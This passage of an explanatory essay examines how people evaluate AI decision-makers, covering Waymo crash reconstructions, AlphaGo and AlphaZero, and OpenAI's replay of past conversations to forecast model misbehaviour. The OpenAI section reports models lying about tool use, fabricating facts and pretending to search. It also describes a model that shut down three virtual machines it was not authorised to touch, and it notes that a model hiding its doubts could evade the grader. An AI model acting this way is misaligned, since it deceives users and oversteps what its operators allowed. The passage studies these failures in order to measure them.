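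Participants' trust ratings rose only slightly with a decision-maker's alignment. The correlations were 0.22 when the researchers matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. This is compatible with the forced-choice result, because someone who slightly prefers the aligned system will choose it every time, even if she has little trust in either.

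UK researchers tried the method with British military medics in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes scenarios on a computer and in virtual reality, after which participants reviewed the decisions of another "medic" and only then learned that it was an AI. Hiding this helps to separate their opinion of the decisions from their opinion of AI, but it doesn't show whether they would delegate to a system they knew was not human.

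Willingness to delegate is also weak evidence that a system decides well. A medic who strongly favours her own unit may prefer a system that does the same, but patients from other units would have good reason to object. And the medic and the system may make the same choices for different reasons, as the manager and the refund agent did.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan et al., 2026) separated decisions from reasons in an experiment with 121 people. The researchers measured participants' values with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For someone who put family first, one adviser would recommend refusing the promotion because being present for children is how parents care for them. Another would also recommend refusing, but to stay free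 for a bigger offer later. The third would recommend accepting because the extra money would support the family.

Participants most often chose to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, picking it in 40% of cases. They may have wanted another view from someone who cared about the same things. However, the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from their values and did not ask what they would do, so some participants may have chosen this adviser because they agreed with its recommendation.

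The preference weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. They shifted towards the adviser that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured, although they did not consistently favour any one adviser. Unlike the medics choosing between two systems, they could also refuse all the advisers. They did so in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf.

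## Re-running fatal car crashes with an automated driver

A shadow run is a poor test of a self-driving car because any braking changes the situation the car faces a second later. Engineers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, therefore used a simulator, where their system's decisions take effect. They reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their system.

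*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) starts from reconstructed crashes because fatal crashes are so rare. It cites an estimate that an automated system would have to drive more than 10 billion miles to show statistically that it prevents deaths. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019.

### Rebuilding a crash

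Chandler had 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. Waymo obtained records for 92 of them, including police reports, photographs, witness statements and sometimes data from the vehicles' own recorders. It excluded one crash because the road had changed too much. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how everyone was moving before each of the remaining 91 crashes. Its experts did not know that Waymo would run the simulations or what they were for, so they could not bias the results in Waymo's favour.

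Scanlon and colleagues then gave each party a role. The *initiator* made the first unexpected move, such as turning left in front of oncoming traffic, and the *responder* had to react to it. The initiator was not necessarily legally at fault. Waymo's system could replace only the drivers of cars and other light vehicles without trailers, on mapped roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace, 52 initiators and 39 responders. When both drivers in a crash qualified, the engineers simulated it twice, replacing a different driver each time.

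The engineers worked out where the two vehicles' paths would cross if neither reacted to the other, then adjusted the starting point of Waymo's system so that it would get there at the same time as the other vehicle. Suppose the original driver was doing 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. Waymo's system keeps to the limit, so if it replaced that driver 200 metres from the junction, it would arrive about three seconds later and the other car would be gone. This would avoid the crash without testing how the system reacts to danger. The engineers also started the system far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other party, and let it drive as it normally would.

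The simulator also imitated the sensors' delays and limited range. The engineers ran every case five times and kept the worst result. They estimated the risk of serious injury from the speed and angle of impact, then classed each crash as avoided, lessened (a lower risk), unchanged or worse.

| Outcome with Waymo's system | Replacing the initiator | Replacing the responder |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided | 52 | 32 |
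| Lessened | 0 | 4 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 3 |
| Worse | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **52** | **39** |

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because a sober driver who obeyed the signals would have avoided most of these crashes too. The system avoided them by stopping at red lights, staying in its lane and waiting for a gap before turning, and it never had to brake hard or swerve.

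The responder's role is harder because someone else creates the danger. The system avoided 32 of these crashes (82%), 20 by ordinary driving such as slowing down early and 12 by urgent braking or steering. In the four crashes it made less severe, another vehicle turned left across its path. The responder's impact speed fell from 39 mph to 13 in the best of these cases and from 43 to 35 in the weakest. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, once while it was waiting at a red light, and there was little any driver could have done.

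### Why the original drivers are a poor yardstick

Every crash in the Chandler records is one that people failed to avoid. Suppose two equally good drivers each fail at random in one dangerous situation out of 100. If someone re-runs 100 of the first driver's crashes with the second driver, the second will avoid about 99 and look superior. The first would look just as superior in a re-run of the second's crashes. In the hospital trials, researchers could also count the patients whom only the clinicians got right. Crash records can't provide the equivalent count, because a situation that a person handled well and Waymo's system would have handled badly never became a fatal crash.

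The people in these crashes were also an unusual group. Police reported that many were impaired, and others may have been drowsy or distracted, so they were easier to outperform than typical drivers.

A fairer comparison needs a competent person in the same position. Researchers can't repeat the crash with the original drivers and wouldn't put volunteers through it. They can stage emergencies in a driving simulator, as *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) did to study how people choose and carry out evasive manoeuvres, but the same emergency can surprise a volunteer only once. Waymo's engineers built a model of a driver instead.

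### An attentive driver made of equations

They called the model NIEON, for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. The model has to specify when the driver responds, which is difficult to determine for real traffic. In a laboratory, response time can be measured from the moment a light comes on. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that conflicts on the road often have no such clear starting signal. An older approach used fixed response times, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprise. In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring from the moment the driver first sees something that contradicts what she expects.

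Take an oncoming car that turns left across the driver's path. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Analysts write down what the driver believes at first (the other car will wait) and the surprising alternative (it is turning in front of her).
2. They mark the moment when the other car's movement first conflicts with her belief. The clock starts here.
3. They mark the moment when this build-up of evidence ends. The interval between the two marks is the *ramp-up time*.
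4. A statistical model converts the ramp-up time into a response time. Waymo fitted it to recorded crashes and near-crashes in which people had their eyes on the road. NIEON uses the model's single best estimate.

NIEON responds early if the other car lurches across, because the evidence builds quickly, and takes longer if the car creeps forward. Different kinds of conflict need different versions of the procedure. For example, *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) describes drivers who see a car coming at them in their own lane and wait before doing anything. A general-purpose reaction time would not account for that wait.

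Once NIEON responds, its braking builds to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared in just over a quarter of a second. The simulator tries braking alone, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right, and keeps the one with the best outcome. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, and that no human driver is as consistently attentive as NIEON. Both differences lead the model to overstate how well people perform.

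In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran NIEON through the Chandler crashes. They left out the three rear-end collisions and the 20 crashes that Waymo's system had avoided by ordinary driving. The remaining 16 conflicts required a driver to act urgently.

| Outcome in 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
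| Lessened | 4 | 5 |
| Not lessened | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's system avoided only two more crashes than NIEON. If the two were equally good and each of those crashes was equally likely to favour either one, both would favour Waymo's system one time in four. The injury estimates are firmer evidence, since the estimated injury risk was lower with Waymo's system in all six crashes that NIEON failed to avoid. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to earlier responses. In three of the six, NIEON hit the other vehicle before starting to brake or steer.

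The results therefore show that the system reacts sooner than an attentive person, but not whether it understands the road as she does.

### What NIEON inherits

NIEON takes over only when a conflict begins, at whatever speed Waymo's system is driving by then. If the system approaches a blind corner too fast, NIEON starts at the same speed, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the mistake. In one of the Chandler crashes, the original driver was travelling just under the speed limit. Waymo's system drove at the limit, so NIEON started at that speed too, and its simulated collision was slightly more dangerous than the real one.

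Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They wanted to isolate the response to an emergency, and they suggest a separate reference model for the caution that keeps a driver from getting into one. The omission matters a great deal when a sensible driver could have anticipated the danger, but little when somebody runs a red light at speed without warning.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite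 lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her. She fell, then got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo published its own account, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), a few days later. It said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, based on its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the reduction a demonstration of its system's safety benefit but did not name the model or show the calculation.

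If we assume, as a rough approximation, that both drivers brake steadily at the same rate *a*, each travels (*u*² − *v*²)/2*a* while slowing from speed *u* to speed *v*. The numerator is 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo car and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled human, so the human would have braked over little more than a third of the distance. At NIEON's maximum braking, the difference is just under two metres, which a car at 17 mph covers in about a quarter of a second. The Waymo car having that much advantage over an attentive person is quite believable.

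By the same arithmetic, the car would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had been doing 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. Stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225, which is less than 253. This assumes that she stepped out the same distance ahead and that the car braked as it did. The modelled human, who reacts more slowly, would have stopped in time from any speed below about 10 mph. These are estimates from rounded speeds, but they suggest that driving slightly slower could have mattered as much as reacting faster, which a comparison that gives both drivers the same approach speed cannot show.

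Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving safety, makes this objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He thinks Waymo's argument relies on something like NIEON, which starts once the child is visible. He argues that a careful driver would have seen the double-parked cars at drop-off time and slowed down beforehand. Waymo wrote that the girl entered the road "suddenly", but Koopman thinks anyone should expect a child to step out between cars outside a school. His objection concerns the first step of NIEON's procedure, where somebody has to decide what the driver expects, because a driver who thinks a child may run out will be much less surprised when one does.

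In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wanted Waymo to release its video, which might show what the child was doing before she emerged.

Others defended Waymo or criticized it more strongly than Koopman did. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets, who considers speeding and distracted people a more persistent danger to children and thinks more Waymo cars, along with better street design, would make the streets safer. Leaders of the Teamsters union called on the state to suspend Waymo's permit. The union also objects to robotaxis because they threaten drivers' jobs.

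Koopman is right about what the comparison leaves out, but it doesn't follow that a typical human would have done better. The car was already 8 mph under the limit, and Koopman concedes that outsiders don't know whether it had adjusted to the school traffic. Recording drivers' speeds past the queue at drop-off would show how people drive there. Without those recordings, the careful driver who slows to 10 mph and the attentive driver who arrives at 17 mph are both hypothetical.

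The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is also investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The investigation also covers how the system is meant to behave around schools and what the car did after the impact. NHTSA has not published a conclusion. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over a different problem, violations around school buses, as Claims Journal reported.

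### Road users who do not react

In the Chandler simulations, the other party never responds to Waymo's car. A driver who turns left keeps turning at the reconstructed speed, even if the real driver braked hard. Scanlon and colleagues consider this generally conservative, because people often try to avoid a crash, which would make the system's task easier.

That is probably true of most of these crashes, but reactions can also make things worse. A frightened driver may swerve into the space the automated car has chosen as its escape route. Most of the surrounding traffic is also missing from the simulation, because police records seldom describe vehicles that weren't involved. The simulated car can therefore brake hard without being hit from behind, and no passing lorry blocks its view.

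People also react to each other before there is any emergency. A driver may have turned left because she misjudged the speed of an approaching car that was speeding. If that car had kept to the limit, she might have turned safely or waited, but the engineers' timing adjustment makes the two cars meet anyway. Other crashes might happen only with an automated car, for example because somebody misreads what it is about to do. Researchers who replay recorded conversations can have a language model play the user and respond to the agent, but the simulated human drivers in Chandler could only repeat what they did in the original crash.

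Each crash also had only one reconstruction, apart from some variation in the timing of traffic lights. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the system avoided some crashes by small margins, so a slightly different speed or position might have changed the result. The five repeated runs gave almost identical results, which shows that the simulator is consistent, but all five used the same reconstruction and would share any mistake in it.

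### Waymo as developer and examiner

Waymo's employees built the driving system, the simulator and NIEON, and wrote both Chandler studies. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) described the first as "intended to prove" that the company's cars are safer than people. But the engineers made several choices that count against their own system, such as keeping the worst of five runs in the first study and assuming in the second that every part of the software was running unusually slowly.

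Waymo's publicity piece *Replaying real life* (2021) was less careful. It reported that the system had avoided or mitigated 100% of the crashes in which it was not struck from behind. That is accurate, but it groups a crash in which the car still hit a motorcyclist at 35 mph with those in which it hit nobody.

Waymo also uses NIEON to help decide whether new software is ready for the road. Kusano and colleagues explain that the system must do at least about as well as the model in each group of similar scenarios, so that good results with cars cannot hide bad ones with cyclists. NIEON is a demanding standard for emergencies, but Waymo chose it and could make it easier to beat by giving the modelled driver a slower response. The test also does not cover every kind of failure, because the crash scenarios from Chandler all began with human mistakes, and an automated driver may make mistakes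 that no person has made before.

An outside team could request the same public records and rebuild the Chandler crashes, but it would need Waymo's software to run them again. The federal investigators of the Santa Monica collision have better evidence because they have video from both the car and a school camera. With it, they can examine how the car approached the queue as well as how quickly it braked.

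## Go and chess programs that decide better than their reviewers

The best Go and chess programs play better than people do, so a move that looks like a mistake to an expert may be one, or it may be better than anything she would have found. She may not even know whether something went wrong, unlike people investigating why a car hit a child, which everyone agrees should not happen.

### Move 37

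In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players rarely do this so far from the edge because it lets the opponent secure the territory between the stone and the edge.

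One English-language commentator called the move very surprising, and the other said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee left the room for a while, then spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply. Fan Hui, a European champion who advised the AlphaGo team, also found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the stones AlphaGo already had on the board.

AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play a given move. Google reported after the match that the estimate for move 37 was 1 in 10,000. This is the reverse of forward simulation, because the agent is predicting the human. The figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was, and most moves that no expert would play are bad. In game four Lee played a move that was just as improbable and won that game.

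Opinion of move 37 changed quickly. On the day of the game, Kierulf wrote in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) that the move made AlphaGo's odd earlier moves work, and that AlphaGo ended up with 10 points of territory in that area. A year later, Google DeepMind (2017) quoted the professional Zhou Ruiyang as saying that after AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (AI Sensei, 2019) reviewed the game with a later program, KataGo, which would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere and then played the same move.

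### What the win shows about the move

Lee resigned when he was a few points behind, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016). AlphaGo had therefore played better over the whole game, but it might also have won with an ordinary move 37, or even despite the one it played. One of AlphaGo's researchers told the University of Toronto that it is generally hard to say which moves in Go are decisive.

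Suppose, for illustration, that AlphaGo would win 80% of games after the best move in that position and 75% after a slightly worse one. One win would then multiply the odds that it played the best move by only 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07. Telling the two moves apart reliably would take about a thousand games from each.

KataGo's choice is better evidence because it concerns this position rather than the result of the game. But KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so the two programs may share some mistakes.

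Strong programs make mistakes, and researchers can count them in positions simple enough for a computer to solve exactly. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a study of two programs for the board game Awari that people had assumed were almost perfect. They chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases. In a related thesis, *Analyzing KataGo*, KataGo had a success rate of 90.8% in matches against an exact solver for Go endgames. Other researchers trained opponents to exploit particular weaknesses in KataGo, and those opponents won over 99% of their games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* names large fights and unusual shapes as two known weaknesses of such programs. An expert has more reason to suspect a strange move in such positions.

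Even DeepMind could not always tell whether a strange move was a mistake. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) described an early move by AlphaGo in game five that looked like a mistake but could have been creative. AlphaGo won that game too, but the win did not show which it was.

### Finding what AlphaZero knows

A reviewer who cannot beat a program may still learn from it. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, taught itself chess without seeing any human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts inside its neural network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

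They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on Elo, the usual chess rating scale, which gives it an expected score of about 61% against the other. Anything AlphaZero had learned between the two versions was likely to be fairly advanced.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers, one list per layer. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, a set of weights for the numbers in one list, which together give the position a score. For each starting position, AlphaZero's search produces the line of play it chose and others it rejected. The researchers looked for a vector, with as few non-zero weights as possible, that scored the chosen line higher than the rejected ones at each step. Suppose a layer's list was (2, 5, 1) for the chosen line and (2, 1, 1)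 for a rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 1, so whatever the middle number represents may be what the plan is for. For plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers looked for a vector that scored the chosen line lower.

The real layers are much longer, with 16,384 numbers in each of the two the researchers focused on. They chose these late layers because AlphaZero's games produced more independent patterns there than grandmasters' games did (8,269 against 7,857 in one of them). Work on a different chess network also suggests looking in late layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the network's early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy and its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

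Many of the vectors would be useless or fit only one position. To filter them, Schut and colleagues found more positions that satisfied each concept's conditions. They trained a student to copy its teacher's moves on some of these positions, then tested it on the rest. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher less than 20% of the time. For comparison, a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

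The researchers then tested each remaining vector for novelty by trying to reconstruct it from patterns in AlphaZero's games and, separately, from patterns in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match no matter how many patterns they used, which removed 27.1% of those vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the teaching stage, and 17 or 18 would also pass the novelty test. Passing the novelty test shows that human games express a concept poorly, at least as AlphaZero's network represents those games, but a grandmaster may still have had the idea and never played it.

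### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took the student's place. Each worked on three or four concepts, starting with a test of four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and took a second test, with new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random and never told the players what the concepts were.

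| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average improvement was statistically significant. A cruder check, which counts only rises and falls, gives weaker evidence. If the two were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about one time in 18.

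Schut and colleagues describe no control group, so the players might have improved because the later puzzles happened to be easier, or because they had learned to expect counterintuitive moves in general. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities, though they think players this experienced are less prone to the second. A control group of other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions between the two tests. The researchers made that comparison with the student network but not with people. The study had four participants, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept.

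A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero is so strong that its move is usually better when the player chose a different one, but a player who found an equally good move would have received no credit.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn beside the king, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later it gave up its queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6. This sacrifice leaves White better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king. It would lose if the pawn had not moved. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

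### When a reviewer's own reasoning is a fair standard

A reviewer who played better than AlphaGo could have judged move 37 by asking what she would have done. The argument that a weaker reviewer can't do this has four premises:

1. If a reviewer and an agent choose differently and only one choice is right, one of them has made a mistake.
2. Their disagreement does not reveal which of them made it.
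3. Without further evidence, the mistake is more likely to belong to whoever makes more mistakes in decisions of that kind.
4. A check that does not depend on the reviewer's judgement can identify the mistake, however weak she is.

So a reviewer's own reasoning is a sound standard for judging the agent only if she is at least as reliable as it is or can check for errors independently.

A disagreement can be worth investigating even when the agent is probably right. Suppose there are two options, the agent is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 23 of every 100 cases, and the agent will be right in 19 of those and the reviewer in four. Overruling the agent every time would therefore make the decisions worse, but the agent's error rate is 17% where they disagree and about 1% where they agree. If the reviewer has time to look closely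 at only some of the agent's decisions, she should pick the ones she disagrees with. As in a silent trial, checking only disagreements misses any mistakes the two share.

The third premise is also limited to decisions *of that kind*, because nobody is equally reliable at everything. The StarCraft agent played well, but its developers knew the rules better.

### A game, a proof and an ethical choice

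People can find out whether a Go program or a human player is more reliable by having them play each other, and can measure the gap with a handicap. Lantz's *Go Lives* discusses a 2026 match in which the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo started with two extra stones, a slight advantage, and beat KataGo in two games out of three. The final score is also an independent check, although judging one move by it takes many games.

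A computer-checked proof is easier to review than a move in Go. The checking program tests every step against the rules of logic, so a reviewer who could never have found the proof can still rely on it. She still has to judge whether the formal statement means what she thinks it means. If someone has defined "prime number" to include 1, the checker may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. She may also accept the proof without understanding why the theorem is true.

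An ethical choice may offer neither kind of help. The medic's choice between two wounded patients has no final score, so nobody can establish whether she or the agent decides such cases more reliably. Parts of the decision can be checked, such as each patient's chance of survival, or whether an irrelevant detail changes the agent's answer. But if she and the agent agree on all the facts and still choose differently, the agent may have noticed a consideration she missed, or it may give less weight to something she is right to care about. The argument gives her no reason to defer to the agent. The argument also depends on the purpose of review being to find the right answer, but people may want an accountable person to make some decisions even if that person is no better at them than the agent.

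### Recognising a decision one could not have made

Reviewers may not have to be as good as the agent, because recognising a good decision is often easier than making one. Fan Hui would not have played move 37, but he understood it within seconds. The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice" after seeing the solutions. Recognition works well when someone can break the reasons into steps the reviewer can check. For example, a serious chess player can compare the positions with and without the pawn advance and see why AlphaZero provoked it.

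It works less well when a decision's value depends on more calculation than the reviewer can follow. The grandmasters still found some of AlphaZero's plans "very complicated". *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

The grandmasters' praise after a game is weak evidence that they recognized good moves, because they knew whose moves they were looking at. A reviewer who expects brilliant moves may mistake a blunder for one. Fan later wrote a commentary, *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, on games the program played against itself, and had to assure readers that one of its moves was not a misprint. Even the results of those games don't help reviewers judge the moves, since AlphaGo both wins and loses. A better test would be to show experts one continuation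 that the program chose and one that it rejected, and ask them which is better without revealing the program's choice.

The medic has no such test, because nobody has the correct answers to check against. If the agent's argument changes her mind, she may have recognised a better decision or been persuaded of a worse one.

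## OpenAI's replay of past conversations before a model's release

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has it answer messages that people sent to the old one, a method it calls deployment simulation. This lets OpenAI estimate how often, across millions of conversations, the new model will, for example, tell a user that it has searched the web when it hasn't. Anyone who sees the record can tell that something went wrong in such a case, whereas judging a strange move in Go takes an expert, who may still be unsure.

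### The five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. *Sample.* OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message and discards the rest.
2. *Resample.* The unreleased model writes the next response.
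3. *Audit.* An automated search looks through the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
4. *Count.* OpenAI adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the procedure for measuring each one, and counts how often it occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. *Check.* After the release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

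The replay resembles a silent trial, except that it uses old cases. As in Waymo's reconstructed crashes, the other party can't react, since the simulation stops after the new model writes one response. A language model could play the user and continue the conversation, but in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed identifying details first. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts may not hold when, for example, someone uploads a contract and asks for advice.

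### Models as graders

There are too many conversations for people to read, so GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, does most of the comparing. It reads each conversation and checks the last response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with self-harm. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty or poor conduct towards the user, such as misreporting what a tool returned.

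OpenAI uses the same grader before and after the release, so comparing the forecast with the later measurement cannot expose the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model invents search results in 60 of every 100,000 responses and the grader detects half of them. It will flag about 30 before the release and about 30 after it, so the forecast will match the measured rate even though the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but the method still predicts the rate the grader will measure, which may differ from the true rate.

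Some categories depend on the model's reasoning as well as its actions. A response counts as a "fabricated fact" only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it isn't. This lets the grader distinguish fabrications from honest mistakes, which a person reading only the answer could not do. But a model that stopped writing down its doubts would score better without becoming more honest.

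People still have to decide what belongs on the list and how much misbehaviour is tolerable, and check the graders against their own judgement. They also have to read individual cases, because a count shows little about how bad each one was. In a simulation with a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and shut down work running on them. A grader may record this as one flag, but a manager would want to know about it before giving Sol access to any systems.

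### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases, which gives 27 changes from one model to the next. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

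Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, because every model scored 0.0% unsafe on the extremism prompts. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining cases and Challenging Prompts in seven, a much smaller gap. The ties are still a weakness, because a test that every model passes can't show whether the next model is better or worse.

The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or about 7. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from much better than that to much worse. The table gives cases per 100,000 responses.

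| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row. Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation forecast almost exactly that increase. The method did worst on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

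Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's behavior about as well as assuming it would behave like GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. Doing better on the larger changes is useful for a warning system, although nobody knows in advance which rates will change.

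The average also depends heavily on the row for fabricated facts, because the scoring method gives common misbehaviour more weight. Without that row, the simulation would have come out ahead. It was briefly ahead even with the row included, because someone had copied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the results and corrected it, even though the correction counted against their own method.

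The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then improved the simulation and registered the published forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, so they could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them. But the March forecasts did not significantly beat either Challenging Prompts or the assumption of no change.

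Less evidence supports the audit. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before that release. They ran this audit after the release, and the result concerns one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found nothing new that the simulation could have missed.

### Where the errors came from

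A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because people's conversations have changed since OpenAI collected the sample. To separate these two errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. The model and messages are the same as in real use, so any difference between this result and GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the simulated environment, apart from chance. The difference between this result and GPT-5.4's result on GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the sample.

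Suppose the real rate is 20 in 100,000, and the simulation gives 10 on the new model's own conversations and 15 on the old model's. The simulated environment halves the rate, and using the old model's conversations then raises it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the real rate is only about 1.3 times the forecast of 15. A developer who saw only the final figure would think the simulation more accurate than it is.

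For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The estimate for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have made it look at least eight times too rare (21 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 8). Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was software that ran the model differently from the real service. They have since fixed it, and the next check after a release should show whether that helped.

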